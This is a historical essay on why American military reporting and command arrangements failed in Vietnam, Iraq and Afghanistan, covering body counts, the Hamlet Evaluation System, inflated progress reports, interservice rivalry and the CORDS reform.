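Not every general who disliked the body count suffered for it. Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, called the emphasis on counting the dead ridiculous. HistoryNet quotes him as saying that he did not know his division's body count and did not much care. He went on to command II Field Force, the headquarters for the region around Saigon, and later became the Army's chief of staff. Julian Ewell, who led the 9th Infantry Division and defended body counts, also rose to command II Field Force. In one operation in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, Ewell's division reported almost 11,000 enemy dead but captured fewer than 750 weapons. Many of the dead were probably civilians, though the Army argued that guerrillas often had no weapon with them. Two generals' careers cannot show how the Army treated thousands of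 captains and colonels, but they make it harder to claim that officers needed a high count to be promoted.

### Grading the hamlets

Body counts could not show who controlled the countryside, so in January 1967 the Americans introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), a monthly rating of security and government control in South Vietnam's hamlets. The American adviser in each district graded every hamlet from A (best) to E (worst) on eighteen indicators. Half concerned security, such as recent Viet Cong attacks and the strength of local defences, and the rest covered administration, schools, health and the economy. Analysts then averaged the grades. Hamlets under Viet Cong control received a V. With more than 12,000 hamlets in the country, a typical adviser had to grade about fifty every month.

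The adviser could not visit every hamlet he graded. He usually spoke little Vietnamese and got much of his information from the Vietnamese district chief, who had superiors of his own to please. The grades were also partly a judgment of the adviser's own work. Even a scrupulous adviser had trouble interpreting some indicators. If nobody had attacked a hamlet for months, the government might have been firmly in control, or the Viet Cong might have controlled it so completely that they had no reason to attack.

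At the end of 1967 the HES rated about two-thirds of the population as living in relatively secure places. A few weeks later the communists launched the Tet offensive, attacking mainly cities and towns across the country. The HES graded hamlets, so the offensive does not prove that its grades were wrong. Still, large numbers of attackers had moved through the countryside without villagers raising the alarm.

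Defenders of the HES argued that its trends were more reliable than its levels. If every adviser is too generous by the same amount each month, the change between months will still be correct. This argument partly answers the worry that advisers grew more hopeful during their tours. Advisers came and went on different dates, so the low grades of new arrivals would tend to offset the high grades of those about to leave. But the trend would be misleading if pressure to show progress rose across the country at once.

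Under a revised version introduced in 1970, advisers no longer graded hamlets themselves. They answered factual questions, and a computer in Saigon turned the answers into grades using weights that the advisers did not know. Advisers could still give false or careless answers, however, and nobody could correct the answers that advisers had not had time to check.

### Honest officers with the wrong measure

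The strongest challenge to the career explanation comes from *No Sure Victory* (Daddis 2009), a history dissertation by a serving Army officer. Daddis disputes the common view that the Army judged the war by body counts alone. Westmoreland's command reported monthly on the balance of forces, enemy incidents, air sorties, lost weapons, road safety, control of the population, and much else. Its officers worked hard at measurement, but few knew which numbers meant they were winning.

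In Normandy in 1944, commanders could measure progress by the ground they had taken. Vietnam had no clear front line, and taking a hill or killing its defenders did not necessarily bring the end of the war closer.

Daddis uses Operation Attleboro, fought northwest of Saigon in the autumn of 1966, to illustrate the difficulty. American aircraft flew more than 1,600 sorties and dropped 12,000 tons of bombs. The Americans reported 1,016 enemy casualties, and General William DePuy, who directed much of the fighting, was very pleased. The Viet Cong division withdrew towards its bases in Cambodia and returned when the American units left. The figure of 1,016 may have been too high, but even an honest count would have been almost as misleading, because the division's political hold on the surrounding villages had not changed.

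Daddis attributes the failure to two causes: few officers had the training or experience to judge progress in a counterinsurgency, and the command never settled on a clear strategy that it could test with its figures. A body count made some sense for a battle with North Vietnamese regiments in the highlands, but it was nearly useless for deciding whether a village in the Mekong Delta was escaping the insurgents' control. Creighton Abrams, who succeeded Westmoreland, thought the security of the population was the proper measure, but he never revised the command's system of measurement to match. The staff went on gathering figures that few people analysed for trends.

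Career incentives can't be the whole explanation for the failure to understand the war, because officers without ambition would have made the same mistake at Attleboro. Someone who holds the institutional reply could say that a superintelligent AI would work out which numbers matter. Perhaps it would, but that would depend on its ability to understand a society rather than its lack of ambition.

Ignorance does not explain everything either. If the only problem had been that officers did not know how to measure the war, their reports should have been too pessimistic about as often as they were too optimistic. Most of the errors were optimistic, so something else was also biasing the reports. Ignorance and ambition probably reinforced each other, since an officer with dozens of plausible measures could pick the one that made his unit look best.

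Rewarding a measure can also change what people do. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once people or machines gain from raising it. They may falsify the number, but they may also actually raise it by neglecting whatever it leaves out. One of Kinnard's generals shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies. Those soldiers' reports may have been accurate, but commanders still did harm by caring too much about the count. Quotas for targets can create the same problem even if no officer lies.

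### What the Army asked for in Iraq and Afghanistan

Wong and Gerras looked for the cause of false reports in the Army's demands. Their study opens with an earlier War College study, from 2002, that added up all the training higher headquarters required of a company commander. The total was 297 days, but only 256 were available. Even an honest, energetic commander had to leave 41 days of training undone, and the Army rarely let him report this.

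They then talked with scores of officers, including captains at two training bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders. Most at first denied ever sending a false report. After about twenty minutes they would start to talk of setting priorities or ticking a box, and then they would give examples of false reports. One squad had its smartest member take an online course nine times so that all nine men would have certificates. In one brigade, companies had to submit their weekly reports before the week was over, so they described events that had not yet happened.

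Many of these reports concerned paperwork that mattered little to the war, but some came from units in Iraq and Afghanistan. A colonel in Iraq had orders to inspect 150 polling stations. He said nobody could have done it, but his unit filled in the spreadsheet anyway. Units in both countries had to prepare a "storyboard", an illustrated slide about each incident. A captain described cutting and pasting from old ones. A senior officer said some units did not report contact with the enemy because they did not want to make the slide.

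Those missing reports would have made the district look safer than it was, although the soldiers were only trying to avoid a chore. An analyst in Kabul who saw reported attacks declining could easily have blamed officers' careerism, or even concluded that the strategy was working.

Wong and Gerras also found that ambition led officers to misreport. The Army was shrinking at the time, and officers feared standing out. If every other company commander reported that all his soldiers had finished a course, the one who truthfully reported 85 percent looked like a failure. Another colonel said that the ratings of partner forces fell when he arrived and rose when he was ready to leave. SIGAR heard about the same cycle, but this colonel was describing his own reports.

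An admission of this kind is more convincing than a complaint about a colleague, but it still has limits as evidence. Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample or check what officers told them against records, so their study can't be used to work out what share of reports was false. They pressed officers who gave evasive answers, which may have drawn out the truth but may also have encouraged exaggeration. The officers also distinguished between reports they thought pointless and reports that mattered. One insisted that messages about troops under fire or casualties who needed evacuation were prompt and accurate.

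The Pentagon staff who received the routine data knew it was unreliable. One said that nobody believed it, and another had sent in inaccurate figures himself when he served in a unit. The Army kept producing the reports because they allowed headquarters to answer questions on time and show that everyone had complied. This fits Crawford and Sobel's model rather well, because the reports continued long after they had stopped conveying much information.

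### Progress on paper

In Afghanistan the demand for progress often came from the top. *Foreign Assistance Lessons from Afghanistan*, by Young, describes what SIGAR learned from more than 1,200 interviews for its studies of the war, which Young helped direct. Young writes that Congress and the administration pressed senior officials for faster results, and that the officials passed the pressure to their staffs until it reached newly arrived trainers. The trainers could not make Afghan units improve any faster, but they could change how they measured improvement.

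In early 2011, none of the Afghan army's 134 battalions could operate independently. At a hearing that March, a congressman asked General David Petraeus, who commanded the coalition, how the pace of progress would change over the next six months. In August the US military renamed the top category from "independent" to "independent with advisers", and by February 2012 it had moved twelve battalions into that category. The number of police units with the top rating rose from zero in August to 39 in January. The Defense Department used seven different systems to rate the Afghan forces between 2010 and 2014, then classified the ratings.

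This could happen without any individual report being false. A battalion in the new top category may well have been independent with advisers. The false impression came from comparing the new category with the old one, which Congress was likely to do because it had asked about the pace of improvement. A new definition can be sensible, and advisers did matter to those units, but seven systems in four years left nobody with a consistent record of whether the Afghan forces were getting better.

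Civilian agencies did similar things, which suggests that the pressure was not unique to officers or to the Army's promotion system. *U.S. Lessons Learned in Afghanistan*, Sopko's (2020) written testimony to a House committee, cites USAID's claim that Afghan life expectancy rose by 22 years between 2002 and 2010. The starting figure was estimated from very limited data. A later World Health Organization report put the increase at six years for men and eight for women. In 2013 Sopko asked the State Department, the Defense Department and USAID to list their ten most and ten least successful projects, and none of them provided the lists.

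Sopko told the committee at the hearing that the government had created "an incentive to almost require people to lie", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He blamed the short tours, and said that claims of success were passed upwards until the president was talking about a success that did not exist. He said an officer who reported this way just wanted a promotion and was not a liar. He also said that contracting officers earned good ratings for how much money they committed, whether or not the projects worked.

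SIGAR's job was to find fault, and its analysts chose which interviews to quote, though they tried to check the interviews against documents. More than 80 percent of those interviewed by the time of the hearing had asked SIGAR to withhold their names. Some feared for their careers, but others feared political or tribal enemies, which weakens the figure as evidence of careerism. In a later report on staffing, SIGAR put part of the blame on the agencies, which had expected far too much of ill-prepared people and then discouraged bad news.

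### The Central Command investigation

In 2015 intelligence analysts at Central Command, the headquarters responsible for American forces in the Middle East and Afghanistan, complained that their superiors were changing assessments to make the campaign against the Islamic State look more successful. A task force of House Republicans investigated and reported in 2016 that the command's intelligence had been more positive than events justified, and more positive than that of other agencies. The task force cited a survey in which 40 percent of the analysts who responded said they had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence during the past year.

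In a 2017 report, the Defense Department's inspector general did not substantiate the most serious charge, that senior officials had falsified intelligence, and found no systematic effort to distort it. But investigators found that many analysts believed their superiors were distorting it, and they criticised how those superiors managed and communicated with their staff.

These findings can both be true. A superior who requires three sources for bad news but only one for good news will produce hopeful assessments without changing any facts, and he may think he is being rigorous. The investigation weakens the case that officers deliberately distorted the intelligence, and it is a reason not to treat every optimistic report as a lie. It is weaker evidence that the assessments were sound, because an honest assessment can still be biased.

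### Telling the causes apart

If career incentives made reports too optimistic, optimism should vary with what the writer stands to gain. It should increase before an evaluation or the end of a tour, and it should be lower among outsiders who see the same evidence with no stake in the result. The partner-force ratings that tracked American deployments fit this pattern. So does the gap that the House task force reported between Central Command and other agencies, though agencies can also disagree for honest reasons.

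If impossible demands rather than career incentives cause false reports, officers should make things up even when the subject is trivial and no promotion is at stake, and they should be more truthful when they see a purpose in the report. That is much of what Wong and Gerras found. They recommended that senior leaders require less and accept reports of 85 percent compliance. An army could do this without changing whom it promotes. Changing promotions alone would still leave officers with 297 days of required training to fit into 256 days.

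Sincere optimism is the hardest to detect, because the officer would say the same in private. It also occurs in armies that win. Daddis notes that American officers congratulated themselves on their first offensive against the Germans, at Saint-Mihiel in 1918, although prisoners indicated that the Germans had already begun to withdraw. Nobody on the American staff seems to have asked whether the attack had succeeded because they were leaving anyway. Better incentives do not correct a mistake like that; someone has to test the belief against evidence that could prove it wrong.

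The causes also overlap. Wong and Gerras describe officers who felt a twinge of guilt the first time they signed something false, but none after many more signatures, until they no longer saw signing as a question of honesty. The colonel whose ratings followed his deployment said that everyone believed what they wanted to believe. He may have started out trying to please his superiors and come to believe the ratings himself.

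One programme in Afghanistan is a partial test of what better arrangements could achieve. The US Air Force assigned trainers to Afghan aircrews for about four years, split between Afghanistan and the United States. Sopko told the House committee that this was the best programme the Americans had, and Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the arrangement with making it easier to track progress. Trainers who stay for four years have less reason to announce a success after six months, because they will still be in the job if it proves false. But a pilot's skill is also easier to judge than an infantry battalion's readiness or a village's loyalty, since it is hard to rate pilots as independent if they cannot land an aircraft.

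## Did rivalry among services, agencies and allies cripple the war efforts?

An accurate report is useful only if it reaches someone with the authority to act on it. In all three wars that authority was split among many people, and nobody in the field held all of it. Soldiers call the remedy unity of command, meaning one person has authority over all the forces and agencies engaged in an effort. American doctrine had long favoured it, yet the United States largely did without it in these wars.

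The armed services, civilian agencies and allies all complicated decisions. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines compete for budgets and missions. Each tends to propose the kind of fighting it already knows, as Komer described. Soldiers and civilian officials work to different timetables, and the side that controls resources such as helicopters usually prevails. Coalition members answer to their own governments, so a commander has to negotiate for things he would otherwise order.

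### Two air forces over North Vietnam

From 1965 to 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder, hoping to slow the movement of men and supplies to the South and push Hanoi into a settlement. The Air Force flew mainly from Thailand and the Navy from carriers off the coast. Pacific Command, headquartered in Hawaii, supervised both, but it was also responsible for the rest of the Pacific, and no officer had Rolling Thunder as his sole job.

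At first the two services flew in alternate three-hour periods, sometimes with chaotic results, according to Vietnam Air Losses' *Route Packages (Nov 1965)*, a page on a specialist history site. Aircraft from two carriers could arrive over the same area without knowing each other's plans. Both carriers belonged to the Navy, so giving one service the whole campaign would not by itself have prevented this.

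Late in 1965 the services divided North Vietnam into six bombing zones, known as route packages. The U.S. Air Force's *Route Packs in Vietnam* explains that the longer-range Air Force fighters generally took the inland targets and Navy aircraft took those near the coast. In April 1966 Pacific Command split the northeastern zone between the two services. Westmoreland took charge of most bombing in the southernmost zone because supplies moving through it affected his battles across the border.

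The zones kept the two services out of each other's way, but they made it hard to move aircraft at short notice. Officially either service could fly anywhere, but when cloud covered a zone, there was seldom time to arrange a strike in the other service's territory. If cloud closed each of two zones on 30 percent of days, independently of the other, crews who couldn't switch zones would lose 30 percent of their missions, while those who could would lose only the 9 percent that fell on days when both were closed (0.3 × 0.3). Neighbouring zones share much of their weather, so the real loss from being unable to switch was probably smaller than 21 percentage points.

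The services also competed. In *Control, Coordinate, or Deconflict*, the Air Force officer Paul Berg quotes General Gilbert Meyers, deputy commander of the Air Force headquarters near Saigon. For a time each service received three new targets every two weeks, and Meyers kept getting calls asking why the Navy had hit its targets and he had not. Berg thinks this sounds more like healthy competition than harmful rivalry. He may be right, but the services were competing to finish a list of targets, and finishing it did not show whether fewer men were reaching the South.

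Berg set out to explain why the senior commanders complained so little. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, who led Pacific Command, told the Senate in 1967 that the arrangement was "working beautifully". General Hunter Harris, his top Air Force subordinate, disliked the zones but had no serious objection to the divided command. General John Vogt, also in Hawaii, thought a single air commander would probably have been better. But he also thought the two services could not have operated without the zones, because coordination would have taken too much work. William Momyer, who ran the Air Force's war from near Saigon, was the most critical, and wrote after he retired that the zones were fundamentally wrong.

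Berg considers three explanations for why the generals were mostly satisfied with the divided command. Each service may have preferred it to serving under the other. The generals may have sided with one another against the civilians who were restricting the bombing. Or they may sincerely have thought the arrangement sensible. Berg prefers this last explanation because it assumes the least about their motives. That is a rather weak reason, since an officer can sincerely approve of an arrangement that also protects his service. Berg also leaves out the lower ranks, though he says they saw things differently.

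Divided command probably did not ruin Rolling Thunder. President Johnson approved targets, limited the number of sorties and decided where aircraft could fly, so in those respects control was more centralized than in most air campaigns. The reasoning behind the bombing was also doubtful, since North Vietnam was too undeveloped to offer many worthwhile targets and, for much of this period, the guerrillas in the South needed little from it. Horwood (2006), in *Interservice Rivalry and Airpower in the Vietnam War*, calls the heavier strategic campaign that the Air Force wanted "almost certainly folly". A single air commander would have wasted fewer missions, but an Air Force general would probably have asked for more of the same bombing.

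### Marines in the villages

In South Vietnam, the Army and the Marines disagreed about how to fight the war. Westmoreland wanted American units to hunt the enemy's large formations. Marine generals, who were responsible for the northernmost provinces, put more weight on protecting villages. From 1965 they formed Combined Action Platoons, in which a squad of about a dozen Marines lived in a village and fought alongside its militia.

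Westmoreland thought the Marines should spend more time pursuing the enemy. He had the authority to order this, but wrote in his memoirs that he did not want to provoke a quarrel between the services. The Marines kept their platoons, which remained a small programme, and the Army carried on as before. Rivalry prevented a common strategy, but it also protected the platoons, one of the few real experiments of the war. With tighter control over both services, Westmoreland would probably have shrunk the programme, while a Marine commander might have extended it to the whole country.

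The two services' quarrel over aircraft is harder to defend. In early 1968 North Vietnamese troops besieged the Marine base at Khe Sanh, and Westmoreland wanted Momyer to control the Marines' strike aircraft as well as the Air Force's. The Marines objected that they trained their infantry and aircraft to fight as a single team because an amphibious force lands with little artillery. But by then they had been fighting on land for three years with help from the Army's artillery. They also feared that the change would set a precedent and that they would eventually lose their air arm, and Horwood has little doubt that the Air Force hoped for this. The Pentagon approved the change as a temporary measure, but the Marines kept practical control of many of their aircraft, and the services were still arguing after the siege ended.

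Momyer's side could point to North Africa in 1942, where the Allies had divided their aircraft among ground units. The Germans had fewer aircraft but could concentrate them against one Allied unit at a time. The Allies did better once they pooled their air forces under one headquarters.

Pooling aircraft also lets a commander send too many of them to the wrong place. John Schlight, an official Air Force historian whom Horwood cites, calculated that Khe Sanh took about half of the American air effort in South Vietnam for two months. In his view this left the communists freer to prepare the offensive they launched in May. Some historians suspect the siege was a diversion to draw American forces away from the cities. If they are right, complete control of the aircraft would have let Westmoreland send even more of them to the diversion.

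Horwood concludes that rivalry over air power had significant consequences but that these are hard to gauge with certainty. He partly blames the wider command structure, because Westmoreland had no authority over many of the aircraft based in Thailand.

### Who ran the war in Saigon?

Komer gives the fullest account of divided management on the civilian side. Below the president, he writes, everybody and nobody was responsible for the war as a whole. Maxwell Taylor, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who became ambassador in 1964, counted about sixty programmes under the American mission by early 1965. Each agency had its own channel to Washington and, increasingly, its own staff in the provinces, so Americans working in the same province could receive conflicting instructions. Before 1969, only a handful of people in Washington above the rank of colonel or office director worked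 on Vietnam full-time.

Officials saw the problem early. In 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, proposed a presidential task force to direct the effort. He would lead it, and Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general known for his work on counterinsurgency, would coordinate the work in Vietnam. The State Department objected to having an ambassador answer to a Pentagon official, and the task force became an ordinary working group under a mid-level diplomat.

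In 1964 Johnson went further, giving Ambassador Taylor authority by letter over the entire American effort in South Vietnam, explicitly including the military. Taylor hardly used it, because he was preoccupied with a series of coups in Saigon and worried that Westmoreland would have two military masters. His successor, Henry Cabot Lodge, had a similar mandate and never used it. From 1964 onwards, then, one American was formally in charge in South Vietnam.

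Komer attributes the failure to habit as much as structure, which suggests that reorganisation alone would not have solved the problem. Civilians left military operations to the soldiers, the soldiers considered police work and pacification civilian business, and Washington traditionally either supported its field commander or replaced him. Pacification advisers in Vietnam got a single chief only in 1967, when Washington forced the agencies to merge their efforts in CORDS.

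### The command that Saigon and Westmoreland refused

American and South Vietnamese forces fought the same enemy under separate commands. In Korea, an American general had commanded the South Korean army and could get poor officers removed. Komer thinks a combined command in Vietnam would have given the United States more influence over the choice of South Vietnamese commanders, whose poor quality was one of the South Vietnamese army's worst problems. John Paul Vann agreed, and in 1967 he drew up a detailed plan for a combined command.

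Phan Huy Quat, South Vietnam's prime minister, had suggested something similar in early 1965, hoping Westmoreland would steady South Vietnam's unruly generals. Westmoreland preferred informal cooperation and offered only a small joint staff, and two leading generals, Nguyen Van Thieu and Tran Van Minh, opposed even that. In May Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, authorised a combined command. But Thieu and another general, Nguyen Cao Ky, had just condemned the idea in press interviews, and the senior Americans in Saigon advised against it.

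Westmoreland opposed American command of South Vietnamese forces mainly for political reasons. He argued that South Vietnamese officers would not learn to lead if Americans commanded them, and the Americans meant to leave eventually. An American commander would also make the communists' description of Saigon as a colonial puppet more believable. Westmoreland thought he had enough influence anyway, because the United States supplied most of the South Vietnamese army's equipment and much of its budget.

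Komer suspects that the American military also preferred to fight on its own. Sir Robert Thompson, a British adviser who had served in Malaya, thought attrition appealed to the Americans partly because it required very little cooperation from the South Vietnamese.

Komer objects that Washington worried too much about offending leaders who had taken power in coups and had no real legitimacy. Most of the governments between 1963 and 1967 fit that description, but this also supports Westmoreland's case against a combined command, since such a weak government could hardly risk putting its army under foreign command. South Korea did so, but it was fighting off an open invasion and its president was a well-known nationalist. A combined command might have given South Vietnam better battalions but a weaker state, and the evidence does not show which effect would have mattered more.

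### One order in Baghdad

In Iraq, the split between civilians and soldiers started at the top. From May 2003, Paul Bremer, a retired diplomat, governed the country as head of the Coalition Provisional Authority. A separate headquarters, led from June by General Ricardo Sanchez, ran military operations. Sanchez reported through Central Command and Bremer reported directly to Washington, so their chains of command met only at the secretary of defense, Donald Rumsfeld.

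Before the invasion, American planners intended to keep most of Iraq's regular army and use it for security and reconstruction. The army dispersed during the fighting, but in the following weeks American officers in Baghdad met Iraqi commanders who offered to bring men back. On 23 May Bremer issued an order that formally dissolved the army, along with the defence ministry and the intelligence services. Civilians at the Pentagon had seen the draft, but some of the American officers working to recall the soldiers learned of the order only after Bremer had issued it.

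The order ended the careers of several hundred thousand men with military training, many of whom still had weapons. Former soldiers protested in Baghdad, and in June American troops shot two of them dead. Within days Bremer's authority said it would pay most of the former soldiers a monthly stipend. By then the insurgency had begun, and some former officers joined it.

The two headquarters then built separate replacements. Bremer's authority began training a new army, small at first and intended mainly to defend the borders. The military needed Iraqis alongside its troops on patrol much sooner, so it raised its own force, the Iraqi Civil Defense Corps, and trained it only briefly. When fighting broke out in Fallujah and across the Shia south in April 2004, a battalion of the new army refused to go to Fallujah, and many of the Corps deserted.

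Bremer has always maintained that there was no army left to dissolve, and that a recall under the old officers would have alarmed the Shia and the Kurds. The conscripts, most of them Shia, had gone home, and looters had stripped the barracks. His argument is serious, and nobody knows how many useful units a recall would have produced. It is easier to blame the divided command for the way Bremer made the decision. The headquarters that had to keep order that summer should have had a chance to object, or at least to arrange for the soldiers' pay before they lost their jobs. Rumsfeld had authority over both organisations, but that did not ensure that anyone compared their plans.

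### Many allies in Afghanistan

For much of the Afghan war, two foreign military missions operated in the country. NATO led the International Security Assistance Force, which began in Kabul and covered the whole country by late 2006. The United States also ran a counterterrorism campaign with a separate chain of command. The officer responsible for a district could spend months winning over its elders and then find that a special operations team he did not command had raided a house there overnight. An American general took charge of both missions in 2008, but some special operations units still reported elsewhere.

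Governments also restricted what their troops could do. Some kept them in one region, and others ruled out certain operations or required commanders to consult the capital first. Germany's soldiers stayed mostly in the north while the heaviest fighting was in the south and east. The coalition's commander could not move battalions to where he most needed them, so he had less usable force than the troop total suggested. But many of these governments, possibly including Germany's, would have sent nobody without the restrictions, because their voters would not have accepted an unrestricted deployment.

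About 25 Provincial Reconstruction Teams, small groups of soldiers and civilians, worked on security, aid and local government. More than a dozen countries led them, each with its own budget and idea of the job. American officers commanded most of the American teams, Germany paired an officer with a diplomat, and a British civilian later headed the team in Helmand. Provinces with rich sponsors received more money than their neighbours, largely regardless of need.

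The services were also still competing with each other. The journalist Rajiv Chandrasekaran reports in *Little America* that when thousands of Marines arrived in 2009, their leaders wanted their own continuous area and aircraft. The Marines went to Helmand, although neighbouring Kandahar had more people and mattered more to the Taliban.

The trouble between soldiers and civilians was the difference in their numbers. SIGAR reports that at the height of the surge there were 99,800 American troops in Afghanistan and just under 600 USAID staff, a ratio of about 166 to one. This slightly overstates the imbalance, because other agencies also sent civilians and USAID carried out most of its projects through contractors, but SIGAR says the combined civilian numbers never came close to the military's. Civilians also relied on the military for food, housing, transport and protection.

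Soldiers and civilians were supposed to decide together which districts to clear and what to build there, but the military, under pressure to show quick results, made or heavily influenced most of these choices. A senior USAID official told SIGAR about a 38-kilometre road that the military wanted in Arghandab, a district of Kandahar. After five kilometres the builders said it was too dangerous to go on. The military asked why they had stopped, so the official flew out with the officers, and they had to turn back because their landing zone was under fire. A commander with authority over everyone would not have prevented this, because the military was already getting its way, but a civilian agency with its own helicopters might have refused to start the road.

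Moving police training from the State Department to the Defense Department in 2005 was a more deliberate attempt at unity, since Defense was already training the Afghan army. Defense had the manpower and could protect its trainers in the field, but it had no doctrine for building a civilian police force. The move meant that soldiers taught the police. Many advisers had no police experience, and some watched television shows such as "Cops" and "NCIS" to learn the basics. State had no standing team of police experts to send either, so leaving the job there might have been no better.

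### When disagreement was useful

The strongest argument for keeping some division is the Pentagon's experience during the Vietnam War, when the secretary of defense had a civilian office of Systems Analysis outside the military chain of command. Komer credits its studies, which showed how hard it would be to win by attrition, with influencing the 1967 and 1968 decisions to stop increasing American troop numbers. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs formally complained about the office's work on Vietnam at least twice. The Joint Chiefs did almost no analysis of their own, according to two of the office's former members, and predictably advised the president to give Westmoreland what he asked for. Under a fully unified command, the president might have received only that advice.

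Letting each district's commander choose his own method reduces the risk that every district fails at once. Suppose five districts need a method for dealing with insurgents, and any commander has a 60 percent chance of choosing one that works. On average three districts get a good method, whether one commander chooses for all five or each chooses for his own. But the chance that all five get a bad method is 40 percent with one commander and about 1 percent (0.4⁵) with five who choose independently. With five, the failing districts can also copy the successful ones. This advantage disappears if the commanders all learned the same thing at the same schools, as most of the Army's had. It also doesn't help when units have to act together, as aircraft over the same target do.

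Hanoi also miscalculated, despite its centralised control of everything it did, which Komer contrasts with Washington's confusion. That control made the simultaneous attacks of the Tet offensive possible. But the planners had expected the townspeople to rise in support, which they did not do, and the southern guerrillas suffered terrible losses in one place after another. Hanoi still gained because the offensive shook American opinion, though it had not planned to win that way.

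The Taliban were much less centralised. Local commanders had considerable freedom, and the Haqqani network in the east ran its own operations, yet the Taliban took Kabul. Iraq's insurgents were even more divided and fought one another.

The United States has also tried to remedy one of these divisions. In 1986 Congress, tired of the services' quarrels, passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act, which let regional commanders organise their forces as they saw fit and limited the services' power to interfere. In the Gulf War of 1991 one general commanded the whole American force, and one air commander directed most of its aircraft. They beat Iraq's army in six weeks. The same law was in force throughout the later wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Interservice rivalry was weaker in those wars than in Vietnam, but they still went badly, so the rivalry is unlikely to have been a main cause of failure there.

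## What changed when the institutions were reformed during the war?

In May 1967 President Johnson merged the American agencies' separate pacification work in Vietnam into Civil Operations and Revolutionary Development Support (CORDS). He placed it inside Westmoreland's military command and put Komer, a civilian, in charge. The United States also made large reforms in Iraq in 2007 and in Afghanistan in 2009, again while the war was going badly. All three are imperfect tests of the institutional explanation, because each time the Americans changed several things at once, and their enemies and allies were changing too.

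### One manager for pacification

*The Johnson Administration and Nation Building*, a history of CORDS's origins, explains why the old arrangement lasted so long. Johnson settled the war's strategy at Tuesday lunches with a few senior advisers. Nobody at the table represented USAID, which ran a growing network of advisers in the provinces. Richard Helms of the CIA, who did attend, recalled that Johnson never asked his opinion on policy. In December 1966, according to the historian John Prados in *The Conundrum of Pacification*, a new office brought the civilian agencies together but left out the military. Komer argued that pacification would win few people over until it could draw on the Army's resources.

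CORDS gave Komer those resources. It put soldiers and civilians in one chain of command, so Komer answered to a general and had officers working under him, some of whom supervised civilians. By 1969 it had about 7,500 advisers, including 1,100 civilians, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2015). By Komer's count, American and South Vietnamese spending on pacification rose from $582 million in 1965 to more than $1.5 billion planned for 1970. If CORDS did better than its predecessors, the extra money may have mattered as much as having a single manager.

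After the reform, military advisers still served short tours, the South Vietnamese still had their own command, and most of the war effort still went into conventional fighting. Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist whom the State Department sent to assess CORDS in 1967, objected to its ideas more than its structure. Fisher (2006) recounts in *The Illusion of Progress* that Huntington thought the programme relied on theories of development that scholars had abandoned years before.

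### Did the countryside become safer?

The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), which had many biases, showed a large improvement in security. It rated 67 percent of villages as secure (grades A to C) at the time of the Tet offensive in early 1968, and 95 percent in the early 1970s. Prados is unimpressed by both figures. About a fifth of the villages in the 67 percent had never been evaluated. After Tet, officials dropped the grades for land reform, public health and literacy, along with the requirement to identify corrupt officials. In 1970 they arbitrarily cut the secure percentage, which then climbed to its peak. Because of these changes, the two figures aren't really on the same scale.

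Still, some of the improvement was surely real, and people who travelled in the countryside noticed it. Vann, who by then ran CORDS in the Mekong Delta, said that during 1969 it became possible to drive to any provincial capital there in daylight. He was judging his own programme, but the British embassy offered an outside view. *Implementing the Village System*, a study of pacification after Tet, notes that the embassy's diplomats had often doubted American claims of progress, yet in May 1969 their defence attaché called the communists' military position in the Delta "weak".

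CORDS had been running for only eight months when the Tet offensive began, so it is hard to know how much credit it deserves. American estimates put the enemy dead in the offensive at 32,000. HistoryNet cites a calculation by the journalist Don Oberdorfer that the Viet Cong lost about 40 percent of their underground political apparatus when its members came into the open. These losses would have made the villages easier for any pacification programme. But someone still had to put militia and officials into the villages before the guerrillas recruited replacements, and CORDS did much of this through its Accelerated Pacification Campaign. The Foreign Service Journal notes that Saigon also began to accept service in local security forces in place of the regular draft, so young men could stay near home and defend it.

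Land reform probably explains less of the early improvement, because the Delta had been getting safer for a year before the Land to the Tiller law of March 1970. Under the law, Saigon gave tenants the fields they farmed and compensated the landlords. This may have helped the gains last, since the Viet Cong could no longer win tenants over by warning that the landlords would return.

Population movement could raise the ratings without any hamlet changing hands. Suppose 60,000 of a district's 100,000 people live in secure places and the rest in contested hamlets. If 15,000 people flee those hamlets for the district town, the secure share of the population rises from 60 to 75 percent. Such flight was common. Prados cites research in which 63 percent of people who moved to the cities in 1967 and 1968 gave reasons connected with the war. For 1969 to 1971 the figure was only 36 percent, so flight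 from the fighting probably contributed less when the ratings rose most.

Prados also thinks the guerrillas may have been waiting. After 1968 they could see that the Americans were leaving, and they had little reason to lose men over villages they might take later with fewer casualties. He says nobody can determine how much of the quiet was due to this choice. But recorded terrorist incidents more than doubled between 1968 and 1971. American commanders took this as a sign of desperation, but it could equally have been retaliation for the Phoenix Program, in which CORDS helped Saigon arrest or kill members of the Viet Cong's political apparatus.

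Phoenix, which aimed at the target Komer said military intelligence had neglected, shows how a reformed institution can still go wrong. President Nguyen Van Thieu set goals for how many members to "neutralize", and the programme reported 19,534 in 1969. Fewer than 150 of them were senior, and only one was someone Phoenix had specifically targeted. In 1970 it reported 22,341, of whom 357 were senior. In the region around Saigon, where a former detective preferred tricking prisoners into talking to torturing them, Phoenix caught about twice as many officials of district rank or higher. Tran Ngoc Chau, an officer who had largely pacified Kien Hoa province in the Delta, estimated that every killing created at least five committed new supporters for the other side.

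Chau's career shows how fragile local success could be. The CIA admired his methods and funded a national school to teach them, and his superiors moved him from Kien Hoa to run the school. By December 1967, Kien Hoa ranked ninth worst of South Vietnam's forty-four provinces.

### From the villages to 1975

In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam attacked with regular divisions and tanks. A month later the CIA reported damage to pacification not only where the fighting was heavy but also in the Mekong Delta, which had gone from the safest part of the country to "a source of considerable apprehension". In Thua Thien, the province around Hue, an American adviser recorded almost the same level of attacks and terrorism in the month before the 1972 offensive as in the month before Tet. South Vietnam survived the attack with help from heavy American bombing.

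CORDS closed the following year, when the last American troops left. North Vietnam's final offensive in the spring of 1975 took eight weeks, and this time American bombers did not return. The village militia that could keep guerrillas out of a hamlet could not stop an armoured column.

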